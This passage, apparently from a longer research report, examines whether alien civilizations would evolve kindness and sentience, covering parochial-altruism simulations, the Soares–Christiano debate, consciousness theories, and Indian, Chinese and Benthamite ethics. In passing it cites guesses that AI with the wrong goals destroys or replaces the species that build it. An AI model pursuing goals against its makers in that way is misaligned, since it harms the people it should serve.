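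In the foreword to the same book, the astronomer Frank Drake is wary of generalising from humans alone, but finds it suggestive that altruism is so common among other animals, such as birds that risk their lives for their chicks. However, these animals all evolved on the same planet, and most of the examples involve parents and their young.

### From cooperation to concern

Some of the most complete cooperation in nature involves no concern for others. Liver cells give up their own reproduction for the rest of the body, presumably without feeling anything. Some aphids feed gut bacteria that make nutrients missing from the aphids' diet, and neither can reproduce without the other. The philosopher Holmes Rolston, another contributor to Vakoch's book, thinks "reciprocal altruism" is a misleading name for the exchange of favours among animals and prefers "reciprocity", because each animal is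 serving its own interests.

Concern for another's welfare as a terminal value therefore needs a separate explanation. One possible explanation is that feelings produce useful behaviour with little knowledge or calculation. A mother who loves her child doesn't need to know what a gene is, or to work out each morning whether feeding the child will help pass on her genes. Another possible explanation is that people look for signs that a partner's concern is sincere, because someone who helps only when they stand to benefit may desert a sick friend. If these signs are hard to fake, selection can favour sincere concern over a convincing imitation.

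Mate choice could have a similar effect. Barkow cites a survey by the psychologist David Buss in 37 countries, in which men and women ranked 13 traits they wanted in a long-term partner. "Kindness and understanding" came first and intelligence second. If many alien species chose their mates this way, kindness and intelligence could often evolve together. But people may mostly want a partner who will be kind to them and their children.

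### Altruism that stops at the border

Selection can even favour sincere generosity and hostility to outsiders together. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated this possibility with two inherited traits. Altruists pay a cost to benefit their own group. Parochial individuals are hostile to other groups, while tolerant ones cooperate with them. The two traits make four types:

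| | Tolerant | Parochial |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Contributes to the group and cooperates with outsiders | Contributes to the group and fights outsiders |
| Non-altruist | Contributes nothing and cooperates with outsiders | Contributes nothing and is hostile, but won't risk death in a fight |

Choi and Bowles's *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) describes the program, which starts with 20 groups of 26 tolerant non-altruists. In each generation, every group encounters another. The more parochial members the two groups have, the more likely the encounter is to be hostile. A hostile encounter becomes a war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists.

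Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of the other are parochial altruists, and that everyone else is tolerant. The chance of a peaceful encounter is the product of the tolerant shares (0.4 × 0.6, or 24%), so the chance of a hostile one is 76%. A hostile encounter has a 20% chance of leading to war. If it does, the stronger group has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise the war is a draw. Each fighter on either side has a 14% chance of dying. If the weaker group loses, each of its survivors, fighter or not, then has a 50% chance of being killed, and children of the winners replace the dead.

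After any fighting, the members of each group share the benefits that its altruists produce. An altruist gives up 0.01 to create a benefit of 0.02, which is shared with 25 others, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. In a peaceful encounter, tolerant individuals gain 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, for a total of up to 0.026. Individuals with higher payoffs have more children on average. A child inherits each trait from one parent at random, apart from occasional mutations. A quarter of each group then moves to other groups. The program repeats this for 50,000 generations.

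The simulated population spent most of its time near one of two stable states, one peaceful and one warlike. Near the peaceful state, about 15% were altruists and about 15% were parochial, but only 4% were both, and 24% of encounters were hostile. Near the warlike state, about 85% had each trait, two-thirds had both, and three-quarters of encounters were hostile. Switches between the states were rare but could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Near the warlike state, wars killed 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of one estimate for early humans based on archaeology and studies of small-scale societies.

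Parochial altruists would have had more children if they had been tolerant or selfish. They still spread because their groups tended to win wars against groups with fewer of them. Larger groups and more migration made parochial altruism rarer, because both made groups more alike.

Tolerant altruists come closest to impartial concern, and they stayed rare near both attractors. In peacetime they lost out to tolerant members of their own group who contributed nothing, and in wartime they did not fight. They were rare partly because Choi and Bowles kept each group's size fixed in peacetime to isolate the effect of war, so a group of tolerant altruists could not outgrow its neighbours by cooperating better. The simulation shows that war can be enough for altruism to evolve, but not that war is necessary. The review *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes that other theories trace human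 cooperation to raising children together or to finding food. If one of those theories is right, generosity and hostility need not go together on other planets.

Choi and Bowles acknowledged that nobody had found genes for these two traits. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (2025) that most scholars now consider the genetic version of the model implausible, because critics have rejected several assumptions that tied it to prehistory. The model might still describe attitudes that people learn, which Böhm and colleagues tested in five studies with a total of 1,121 people. Participants divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and then between a member of their own group and a member of another. They could keep none of the money in the second task, so it measured favouritism separately from selfishness.

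In 43% of measurements, people were generous and treated the two groups about equally, while in only 14% they were generous but mildly favoured their own group. These results are more encouraging for impartial concern than the simulation, although most of these people lived in Germany or the United States and were not at war with the other group. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who do fight their neighbours, 100 of 111 participants mildly favoured their own people over a hostile group. Those who lived near the border, where more people had recently been involved in fighting, were more generous to other Nyangatom than those further away, but were no more parochial.

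In the United States, the same people showed slightly more favouritism when they saw more conflict between two groups. The original model can't represent this, because it gives each individual a single attitude towards all outsiders. So favouritism may depend on who the outsiders are and how threatening they seem, and a civilization that no longer had enemies might show less of it.

A species' past rivals could also affect how it treats outsiders. Barkow suggests that human intelligence grew partly because bands of humans fought each other, and that the survivors became suspicious of outsiders but able to make alliances and redraw the boundaries of their group. A species that became intelligent through a long struggle with another intelligent species might instead distrust every other kind of mind. Its members could be devoted to each other and still immediately see humans as a threat.

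### How concern could outgrow its causes

Many humans care about animals and about strangers who will never help them in return. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has suggested that human concern is this wide because our ancestors' success depended on non-relatives as well as relatives, because they could not calculate exactly how much each act of kindness would benefit them, and because natural selection has not had time to narrow our concern again.

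An invented example shows why the inability to calculate could matter. Suppose a person has 100 chances to help. In 90 cases the other person will return the favour, for a net gain of 3 each, and in 10 cases a stranger never will, for a loss of 1 each. Someone who helps everybody gains 260. Someone who investigates first and helps only the 90 gains 270, but if each investigation uses up 0.2, they end up with 250 and would have done better to help everyone. If a cleverer species used up only 0.05 on each investigation, the investigator would end up with 265, more than someone who helps everybody. So the intelligence that makes a civilization possible could also lead selection to remove its kindness to strangers who won't return it.

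Whether selection removes indiscriminate kindness depends on how much time it has. Suppose that people with this trait leave 0.1% fewer descendants per generation than other people. In a simple model of selection, the trait takes about 9,200 generations to fall from 99% of the population to 1%, which for humans would be about 230,000 years. If a species went from its first farms to spaceflight in 10,000 years, or 400 generations, the trait would fall only from 99% of its members to about 98.5%. If people with the trait left 5% fewer descendants instead, the fall from 99% to 1% would take only about 180 generations. Kindness that slightly reduces the number of descendants could therefore easily survive until a species developed spaceflight, but kindness that greatly reduces it probably couldn't.

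Yudkowsky's short story *Kindness to Kin* is about kindness that depends on kinship. A being whose feelings obeyed Hamilton's rule exactly would die to save three siblings, but not a million strangers. It could still keep promises, trade and help to build a city, since it can benefit from all of these without affection. Its love for its family would be as sincere as ours. Soares's conditions suggest that such beings are likely to evolve where families are large enough to meet most needs, or where relatives are so easy to recognise that feelings never extend to anyone else by mistake.

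### Whether another species would repeat it

In 2022, Soares argued against the hope that kindness is a natural result of growing up among other minds. The argument was mainly about AI, but much of it applies to aliens. It consists of four propositions:

1. Kindness is only one way to do what it did for our ancestors. It helped them to form alliances and win trust, but a record of honesty could do that too. So could a mind that others can read easily, or a complete merger with one's allies.
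2. Human kindness has many details that could have been different. These include how far people adopt each other's goals, how long their patience lasts, which kinds of cheating they notice, and how power corrupts them.
3. Empathy seems to depend on a quirk of the human brain. People probably use the same machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, so imagining someone else's pain can hurt. A mind that used separate machinery might understand pain perfectly and not be troubled by it.
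4. Reflection may destroy whatever kindness a mind starts with. A mind that cares only about people it can see might remove the inconsistency by ceasing to care about anyone.

The first proposition is the hardest to assess, because the mechanisms described earlier reward helpful behaviour whatever produces it. An alien society might function without concern for others if its members could rely on contracts or read each other's minds. But a species has to cooperate long before it has courts, and evolution can only modify animals that already exist. If most intelligent species begin with parents who care for their young, evolution may extend that care to friends more easily than it produces something new. Concern for others would then be common among species that raise their young, and less so among those that abandon their eggs.

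One reply to the second proposition is that many different starting points could lead to the same value even if its details are contingent. Flight evolved more than once, and as Kershenbaum points out in the interview with Quanta Magazine, the wings of different animals differ in detail but all generate lift. Alien kindness might likewise have different triggers and limits and still be recognisable as kindness. The comparison is imperfect because wings are nearly the only way to fly, while kindness may not be the only way to cooperate. Even a species as patient, forgiving and generous as humans would be far from impartial welfarism if it cared only about its own kind.

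In *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), another of Yudkowsky's stories, humans meet a species that eats most of its own children, who can think and suffer. The adults regard eating them as the heart of morality, because their ancestors had far more young than a group could feed, and anyone who spared their own was cheating the rest. These aliens cooperate, make sacrifices and punish cheats. Reciprocity and reputation hold their society together, but they enforce a practice that horrifies the humans. Such a species may not exist, but the story is a useful warning against inferring concern for suffering from a strong sense of duty.

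The researcher Beren Millidge answers the third proposition by arguing that a brain learns to predict which situations will be good or bad for it, and applies what it has learned to similar situations. Seeing another animal in pain resembles being in pain, so it feels somewhat bad too. Empathy would then be a by-product of learning, and evolution would need to add something to suppress it, for example towards prey. If this is right, many alien animals might start out with some empathy, provided that they learn in this way and represent others partly as they represent themselves. But a predator that felt its prey's pain at full strength would starve, and evolution can easily remove a by-product that becomes harmful.

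The fourth proposition shows only that reflection could destroy kindness, not that it usually does. Soares gives an example in which reflection makes someone kinder. A person enjoys mocking their opponents but has a slight doubt about it, and on reflection they side with the doubt. It isn't clear what determines whether reflection will make a mind more or less kind.

### How much kindness to expect

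A species could also care about others only slightly. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, has argued that slight kindness is fairly likely to arise in other minds, including artificial ones. Christiano uses "kindness" to mean respect for the preferences of weak beings that happen to exist, and estimates that humans would devote more than a millionth of their resources to it. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, a millionth is 100,000 stars, which would be more than enough to leave a weaker species in peace.

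Christiano thinks selection would not remove kindness, because the disadvantage is so small that selection hardly acts on it. The more varied a mind's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is kind. Humans also have kind preferences, and Christiano regards even that single example as better evidence than anyone's intuition about which minds are possible.

Yudkowsky, arguing against expecting kindness elsewhere, lists about ten features of human history and psychology that contributed to human kindness, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand others. Christiano replies that such a long list makes kindness look less like a fluke, because if many separate factors each add some kindness, other species should have some of them or similar ones.

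The disagreement depends partly on how the factors combine. Suppose there are ten independent factors, each present in half of all intelligent species. About 99% of species then have at least two. If each factor adds a little kindness by itself, nearly every species is at least slightly kind, but if kindness requires all ten, only one species in 1,024 has it. We can't tell from humans which is true, because a species with all ten would be kind either way. Animals with only some of the factors would be better evidence. If those with more factors tended to treat outsiders a little better, that would support Christiano's view.

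Soares objects that respect for the preferences of the weak can take many forms, most of which wouldn't be good for the weak. A powerful species might grant a young civilization's every wish and let it ruin itself. Humans who met a primitive and unfriendly species might rather teach it friendship than give it what it wanted. Christiano answers that ordinary kindness is less fragile than this. When people see that someone hates their help, they usually try something else. They also don't need a complete theory of another creature's wishes to know that it would rather not be killed.

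Even if Christiano is right, slight kindness falls well short of impartial welfarism, because it is slight and because it concerns what weak beings want rather than how happy they are. But it would make needless cruelty to outsiders less likely, and later moral arguments could build on it.

Soares also guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with AI that doesn't share their values. Soares guesses that many of the rest would trade with humans grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker, while a smaller share would be friendly, but describes the figures in these guesses as rough and unstable. Soares expects evolved aliens to have more in common with humans than AI with the wrong goals would, because a similar process produced aliens and humans, but doubts that 90% of spacefaring species share very many traits. Soares also thinks it plausible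 that most advanced aliens feel nothing. Such aliens might still be friendly, but they could not learn from experience that suffering is bad.

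## Whether other civilizations would feel pleasure and pain

If most advanced aliens feel nothing, few civilizations have the most direct route to impartial welfarism. A creature that has felt pain knows what it is like and wants it to stop, so it only has to extend that attitude to others. A species that has never felt anything would have to learn about feelings the way a person blind from birth learns about colour. It could observe that animals give up food to escape certain states, and infer that those states matter to the animals. But it would still need a reason to care, such as a general respect for what others want.

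A species could also be conscious without being sentient, if it had experiences, such as seeing red, but none of them felt good or bad. SelfAwarePatterns' *The semantic indeterminacy of sentience* (2024), a blog post on the philosopher Jonathan Birch's work, describes "philosophical Vulcans", imaginary beings who are conscious and have preferences but no emotions. So evidence that aliens are conscious would not be enough to show that they can suffer.

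### Learning as a sign of experience

Researchers disagree about what consciousness is, so some look for an ability that an animal could not have without being conscious. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who study how consciousness evolved, propose a kind of learning. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) defines it by five features, which a hypothetical fish can illustrate. A striped, humming creature swims past the fish, and a few seconds after it has gone, its poison makes the fish ill. The fish learns to avoid that combination of stripes and humming, although the combination was new to it and the illness was delayed. It then learns to avoid a reef where these creatures gather, building one association on another. If the creatures later lose their poison and turn out to be good food, the fish soon starts to hunt them.

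Birch and colleagues argue that a living organism needs eight capacities to learn like this. They include combining separate sensations into one object, holding information over time, judging things good or bad, and telling its own movements from changes in the world. They think most researchers would accept that an organism with all eight is conscious. An organism with fewer might also be conscious, so this test can't show that an animal isn't conscious.

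Researchers can test the theory on people. If the theory is right, someone who sees an image too briefly to notice it may still learn a simple association from it, but should not be able to learn a new, complex pattern from it or link it to something that happens after a delay. If people could do either, this kind of learning would not require conscious experience.

Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, argue that consciousness gave animals the new goals of satisfying the needs they feel. A thirsty antelope feels relief many minutes before its salt balance recovers, so it can leave a waterhole full of predators sooner. A badly injured animal may feel no pain while fear drives its escape. In both cases, the mismatch between the feeling and the body's condition is useful. Jablonka and Ginsburg also point out that individuals who feel no pain usually suffer injuries and die early.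 But these individuals often lack the body's warning signals too, so this doesn't show that the feeling itself protects the rest of us.

An animal that couldn't learn as the fish does would be very unlikely to invent a radio. So if the theory is right, nearly every biological species with advanced technology is conscious, and probably sentient, since the eight capacities include judging things good or bad. But Birch and colleagues limit their claim to living organisms. They accept that people might build a machine that learns this way but lacks most of the eight capacities, so the theory leaves open whether a civilization of machines would feel anything.

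### Pleasure and pain as a currency

Animals also have to choose between needs that have little in common, such as warmth and food. In *Pleasure the common currency*, Cabanac (1992) proposed that they compare the options by how much pleasure or displeasure each brings, and choose the one with the highest total. Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004) describes one of Cabanac's experiments, in which people rated how much they enjoyed a video game and then how unpleasant they found the room as it cooled. They stopped playing once the unpleasantness slightly outweighed the enjoyment. Someone who rated the game 6, for example, would stay while the cold scored −5 and leave when it reached −7.

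A single scale for comparing options makes these choices much simpler. If an animal has ten needs, each either urgent or not, its body can be in 2^10, or 1,024, different states. *Health, consciousness, and the evolution of subjects* explains that the best choice also depends on the animal's surroundings, which adds even more cases. Evolution could hardly supply a separate rule for each case, but an animal with a single scale can rank its options in any of them.

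The animal might not have to feel anything to use the scale, though. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, points out that natural selection may have favoured the scale itself, with experience as a by-product. If a bad score is by its nature an unpleasant feeling, then selection for the scores was also selection for feelings. But a score might be only an internal record of value, which could guide choices without feeling unpleasant. Aliens with competing needs would probably evolve a similar scale, but if its scores are only records, this gives us little reason to think they suffer.

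Biologists who study animals face the same difficulty. Some animals put up with more extreme temperatures to get tastier food. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) counts this as some evidence of pleasure and pain, but not as conclusive. Brown and Birch (2025) acknowledge in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* that the nematode worm *C. elegans* also makes simple trade-offs, through a mechanism that is plausibly too simple to support experience.

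### What vertebrates, octopuses and insects can show

Birch and colleagues' survey of animal learning suggests that consciousness evolved three separate times: in vertebrates, in arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs), and in the molluscs that include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. If pleasure and pain are the common currency, they could evolve in any lineage of animals with many competing needs, so there might be more than three origins. But if the currency can work without feeling, an animal's need for one is no reason to expect feeling to evolve.

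If consciousness evolved three times on Earth, that would be strong evidence that it was not a freak accident. Earth has about 35 major groups of animals, and if each had only a one in a million chance of becoming conscious, we would not expect even one to do so. But the three lineages were not fully independent, because they all inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor and may have driven each other's evolution. Ginsburg and Jablonka think that once some animals could learn well, their predators and prey had to adapt or die out, which contributed to the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. Life on another planet might never produce anything like a nerve cell. Alonso and Schuck-Paim also argue that sentience evolves where its benefits outweigh drawbacks such as the energy it uses, which might not be the case there.

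It is also uncertain whether all three lineages are conscious. Honey bees and fruit flies can learn new combinations of visual features, and can learn an association between smells that builds on an earlier one, but Birch and colleagues knew of no hard evidence that these insects have the full set of learning abilities. Mikhalevich describes a deeper, circular problem. Biologists need to compare conscious species with unconscious ones to find out what consciousness is for. But they need reliable signs of consciousness to tell these species apart, and knowing what consciousness is for would help them find those signs.

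### The Copernican argument

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober try to avoid this circle by arguing from our place in the universe rather than from a theory of consciousness. They call a species behaviourally sophisticated if it pursues goals, communicates and cooperates in complex ways, whatever goes on inside it. The argument of Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, has five steps:

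1. Behaviourally sophisticated life evolves independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies.
2. Unless we have evidence to the contrary, we should assume that we are not specially privileged among these species, just as astronomers assume that Earth is not at the centre of the universe.
3. If only humans, or humans and a few others, were conscious, we would be specially privileged.
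4. So we should assume that consciousness is not very rare among these species.
5. If some of them lack consciousness, some important difference should explain why. We should therefore presume that any such species is conscious unless we find a difference of that kind.

The last step is necessary because humans would not be extraordinarily lucky if 10% of these species were conscious. An inability to learn flexibly or a body made of solid wood could count as an important difference, and an unfamiliar chemistry might too. According to *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, the best-known argument that consciousness could not exist in very different materials comes from the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block.

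The first step is an assumption, although Schwitzgebel and Pober think the true number is plausibly much higher than a thousand. The second applies only to some traits and some groups. For example, we have evidence that humans are unusual among things that contain carbon, since most of those things are not conscious, but we have no such evidence about sophisticated aliens. Schwitzgebel and Pober also respond to the objection that everyone is special in some way. They answer that any exact hand of five cards is equally unlikely, but only a few, such as a royal flush, are striking enough to need an explanation. They think that being the only conscious species would be striking too.

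A more serious objection is that only a conscious being can find itself conscious. Suppose there are 1,000 sophisticated species, and either all of them are conscious or only one is. If humans are like a random draw from all 1,000, our being conscious is 1,000 times as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second. If we are instead like a random draw from the conscious species, our being conscious is certain on both hypotheses, so it isn't evidence for either. Schwitzgebel and Pober avoid this result by using behaviour alone to determine who counts as an observer. They ask us to imagine a third species that sees humans as just one species among many. But that species would lack our knowledge that humans are conscious. The argument therefore depends on a disputed choice about how to reason from one's own existence.

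Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that aliens have experiences, not that their experiences feel good or bad. One could repeat the argument for pleasure and pain, since it would also be striking if humans were the only sophisticated species able to suffer. Schwitzgebel and Pober mention another possibility, from the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, that each species might have its own counterpart to consciousness, which gives its members' lives as much meaning as consciousness gives ours. Such aliens might never have felt happy, but still value their own inner states as much as we value happiness.

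Schwitzgebel and Pober don't apply the presumption of consciousness to machines that imitate conscious beings. A toy plays the word "hello" because its makers expected children to hear a greeting, not because it wants to greet anyone. They argue that current language models produce humanlike text mainly because their training rewarded resemblance to human text, so the text is poor evidence of experience, though the models might still be conscious. An alien probe that explores planets and repairs itself probably isn't imitating anybody, so the presumption would still apply to it. A civilization of machines that began by imitating their makers' speech would be much harder to judge.

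### Powerful behaviour without a mind

Soares thinks there is about a 25% to 33% chance that many advanced alien species, rather than few, are sentient. This estimate assumes that Soares's view of consciousness has no huge mistakes, but Soares thinks there is about a one in four chance that it has at least one. In this view, human consciousness is largely an accident of evolutionary history and involves at least one clumsy mental shortcut that other intelligent species might not share.

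Soares doesn't think intelligent behaviour proves that anyone is having experiences, and he uses a thought experiment to show why. A time machine performs a random series of actions, then checks whether the universe is full of paperclips. If it isn't, the machine resets time and tries another random series. The only history that lasts is one in which the actions happened to lead to paperclips, perhaps by producing factories, spacecraft and strong defences against anyone who tried to interfere. To an observer, the machine would seem to plan brilliantly and outwit its enemies, but it only acts at random, checks for paperclips and resets time.

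Soares accepts that nobody could build this machine, and uses it only to show that a process can in principle achieve very difficult goals without consciousness. The example doesn't show that evolution is likely to produce intelligent creatures without consciousness, since animals can't reset the universe when they make a mistake. Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly imagine creatures that act intelligently without any of the usual mental processes, but argue that they could never evolve, because the obvious way to act as if you have a long-term memory is to have one. Aliens therefore probably remember, plan and keep track of themselves. Soares could accept this and still doubt that any of these abilities requires feeling.

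Soares also warns against inferring too much from behaviour we share with other creatures. Suppose all humans silently said "I sneezed" to themselves after sneezing. We could not conclude that dogs do the same, even though dogs and humans sneeze for the same ancestral reasons. An alien might likewise pull its limb out of a fire for the same reason we do, but lack the further response that makes a burn hurt. The same doubt applies to octopuses and bees, so Soares need not accept that consciousness evolved three times on Earth.

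The Copernican argument could outweigh odds like these. Suppose "many" means that 90% of advanced species are sentient and "few" means that 1% are. If humans are like a random draw from all advanced species, we are 90 times as likely to be sentient in the first case as in the second. Odds of 1:3 that many are sentient would then become 30:1, or about 97%, provided they didn't already take our sentience into account. If we are like a random draw from only the sentient species, the odds stay at 1:3. A good theory of consciousness could settle the matter more directly, but Soares has published only hints of the theory behind these odds, so others can't check it.

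Soares is much more doubtful that machines would be conscious. If people created hundreds of superintelligent AI systems independently of each other, he thinks there is about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. If such machines often replace the species that build them, feeling could be rare among the civilizations that last, even if it is common among evolved species.

### Recognising feeling in unfamiliar creatures

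A civilization that feels pleasure and pain could still fail to notice them in others, as humans often have. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, observe that people tend to judge animals by how similar they seem to humans. As a result, mammals receive more protection than birds, and fish receive very little, often because of an unsupported belief that they cannot feel pain. Mikhalevich describes how scientists long underestimated birds because their brains are small and looked too different in structure from mammal brains. Opinion changed after crows and parrots showed sophisticated behaviour and researchers found that part of the bird brain does a similar job to the mammalian prefrontal cortex.

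People can even fail to recognise consciousness in other humans. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch describes patients whom doctors had presumed to be in a vegetative state. The neuroscientist Adrian Owen's group put them in a brain scanner and asked them to answer yes-or-no questions by imagining playing tennis for "yes" and finding their way around a house for "no". Some gave clear answers, with the same patterns of brain activity as healthy people.

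Disagreements about machines are harder to settle, because machines can learn to produce the behaviour that people treat as a sign of feeling. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if a machine behaves exactly like a human, consistency requires us to treat the two alike, since we also rely on behaviour when we judge that other people are conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober disagree because they think it matters how the behaviour arose. We also know that other people have brains like ours and come from the same evolutionary process, so whatever makes us conscious is probably present in them too, but we can't infer this about machines or aliens in the same way.

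An alien scientist would face the same problem when studying humans. Birch and colleagues test their theory on people because only people can report whether they experienced an image. Researchers can then look for similar responses in animals. For example, when a person is shown a face in one eye and a house in the other, they see the two alternately. Fitch and colleagues describe how researchers trained monkeys to hold a button whenever they saw a face. When the monkeys were shown both images at once, they pressed and released the button repeatedly, as if their perception were switching too. Aliens would presumably also begin with reports from their own kind. If their pain always came with a change of colour, they might not recognise that a screaming human was in pain.

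A civilization could also mistakenly attribute feelings to things that have none. Soares points out that people readily imagine rich inner lives for the stick figures in comic strips, and a generous civilization could spend much of its wealth comforting machines that feel nothing.

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests dealing with a very strange being by arranging an encounter in which humans can recognise its purposes and interact with it. In the paper's thought experiment, people bring a featureless white cube back from the Moon, and scientists and engineers eventually find a way to interact with an alien agent inside it. Even then, the paper concludes, people would still have to work out whether the alien was conscious, as they do with an octopus.

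## How often concern for all sentient beings has arisen in human history

Humans are the only species whose moral ideas we can trace through time. If people in unconnected societies kept coming to care about every being that can feel, that would suggest that many different starting points lead to this value, at least among humans. We would need to know how many times the idea arose independently, how close each version came to impartial welfarism, and whether people who accepted it behaved differently.

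### Non-harm and compassion in India

The best-known early doctrines that extend moral concern to animals come from India and centre on *ahiṃsā*, the absence of any intent to harm. *Nonviolence (Ahiṃsā)* (Chapple, 2026) traces ahiṃsā to the classical texts of Hinduism, including the Vedas, and describes it as the first precept of the Yoga, Buddhist and Jain traditions.

Jains extend this concern furthest. Johnson (2006), in *Are Jaina Ethics Really Universal?*, explains that they divide living beings into mobile ones, which have at least two senses and include insects and people, and static ones, which have only touch. The static beings include plants and even single particles of earth, water, fire and air, each of which Jains believe has a soul. Monks and nuns vow not to harm any of these beings, so they watch where they step and inspect their food for living things. Lay Jains vow only not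 to kill mobile beings knowingly. According to the Pluralism Project's *Ahimsa*, Jains are strict vegetarians who also try to avoid potatoes, because a potato is a whole organism rather than the fruit of one.

Much of this breadth comes from a factual belief. Someone who thinks that water can feel and someone who doesn't might both care about everything that feels. Jain doctrine differs more from impartial welfarism in its purpose. Harming a soul brings karma, which binds the person who caused the harm to further rebirths, and the remedy is restraint. A monk could therefore follow the doctrine perfectly without relieving any animal's pain. Later commentators added the more active ideal of compassion, which earns good karma. Johnson thinks lay people influenced this change.

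Lay Jains drive cars and run factories. Johnson describes an industrialist who took up Jain doctrine late in life, concluded that his factories were harming living creatures, and agonised about it in a BBC film, but could not bring himself to give up the business. When Johnson visited him in 1997, he was semi-retired, lived in luxury and looked after temples. Johnson argues that lay Jains have in practice always followed a separate code, and he doesn't regard people like the industrialist as failed monks. The doctrine changed what many people ate, but only a small group of ascetics tried to follow all of it.

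The Buddha, who lived sometime between the sixth and fourth centuries BCE, based non-harm more directly on suffering. In an early discourse he reasons that he wants happiness and does not want to suffer, that others are the same, and that being killed would therefore be as unwelcome to them as to him. Finnigan (2017), in *Buddhism and Animal Ethics*, extends this argument to animals, which early Buddhists believed could suffer. Later Buddhists also argued from the claim that nobody has a lasting self. If pains exist but belong to no one, a reason to remove one is a reason to remove them all, including an animal's. Critics reply that a pain needs someone to feel it. Finnigan adds that the argument may have an unacceptable implication, because someone with no lasting self would also have no reason to stay sober before driving.

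Buddhists ranked animals below humans. The monastic community expelled a monk who killed a person, but a monk who killed an animal only had to confess, and the penalty was lighter for smaller animals. The lighter penalty might reflect a belief that smaller animals feel less. But Buddhists also believed that being reborn as an animal was a sign of moral failure. They still disagree about whether they may eat meat.

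Śāntideva, a monk of the seventh or eighth century CE, probably came closer to impartial welfarism than any other Buddhist writer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva* explains, he urged Buddhists to put off their own final release from rebirth until they had saved all sentient beings from suffering. He hoped to remain in the world as long as space lasts, "destroying the sufferings of the world". He emphasized ending suffering more than creating happiness, and many Buddhists would hesitate to call suffering bad in itself, because they deny that anything has an intrinsic nature.

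These Indian doctrines do not count as separate origins. Finnigan notes that non-harm was already a common principle in the Buddha's time, shared by Buddhists, Jains and the Brahmanical traditions from which Hinduism developed.

### Impartial care in China

Mozi, who lived in China in the fifth century BCE and was probably an artisan, taught that people should have as much concern for others as for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism* calls this doctrine "inclusive care". Mozi's followers, the Mohists, judged practices by whether they benefited everyone, which makes them the earliest known consequentialists. (Consequentialists hold that what is right depends on results.)

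The Mohists sought wealth, a large population and social order rather than happiness. One Mohist text even advises people to eliminate joy along with sorrow and to live by duty. Only humans and spirits mattered to the Mohists, who sacrificed animals to the spirits. So although they were impartial, they were not welfarists in the sense used here, and they left out most sentient beings.

Inclusive care required less in practice than it seems to. A later Mohist said, "In care, no degrees; in practice, begin from what is close." Most people only had to look after their families, help neighbours in need, support orphans and the elderly, and leave strangers in peace. Some Mohists did much more. They condemned wars of conquest, became experts in fortification and hurried to defend cities under attack, including cities where they had no relatives.

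The Mohist movement declined after the Qin dynasty unified China in 221 BCE, and had vanished by about the middle of the next dynasty. Inclusive care wasn't the main reason, so the decline doesn't show that impartial concern is unstable. The Confucian philosopher Mencius called Mozi a beast for advocating inclusive care, but other ancient critics objected mostly to the Mohists' plain funerals, hard living and hostility to music. Confucians absorbed much of the Mohist moral doctrine in a modified form, and unification left little need for the Mohists' expertise in defending small states.

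### Bentham, and how many times the idea arose

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham came closer to impartial welfarism than any of these earlier thinkers. In a book published in 1789, he held that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. In a footnote about animals, he argued that what matters is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

| Doctrine | Who counts | Main aim | Does everyone count equally? |
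|---|---|---|---|
| Jain non-harm | Every being with a soul, including plants and particles of water | To avoid harm and so escape karma | For monks and nuns, nearly; lay people vow to spare only mobile beings |
| Śāntideva's Buddhism | All sentient beings | To end suffering | The aim covers everyone, but monastic rules ranked humans above animals |
| Mohism | All people | Wealth, population and social order | Equal care, but more help for those who are close |
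| Bentham's utilitarianism | Every being that can suffer | More pleasure and less pain | Yes, for equal amounts of pleasure or pain |

The Mohists almost certainly didn't get their ideas from Buddhists, because Buddhism reached China only after the Mohist movement had disappeared. Indian Buddhists didn't get theirs from Europe either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism* notes that Western philosophy had very little influence on Buddhism until recently. It is less certain that Bentham developed his ideas independently, since Europeans had been reading travellers' accounts of Indian vegetarians for centuries. So concern for all sentient beings arose at least once and perhaps twice, and impartial concern for all people arose separately in China.

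This count could be too low. The main Mohist text survived only because someone copied it into a large collection of Daoist scripture, and other thinkers may have left nothing behind. Even so, most societies that left extensive writings did not make equal concern for all sentient beings a central principle.

### How widely people hold it now

In *Moral expansiveness around the world*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023) surveyed 6,665 people, with an average age of 22, at 41 universities in 2019 and 2020. Participants placed each of 30 items (people, animals and other things) in one of four zones, from the inner circle of moral concern (3 points) to outside the moral boundary (0 points). The average total was 45.9 out of 90, or about 1.5 points per item.

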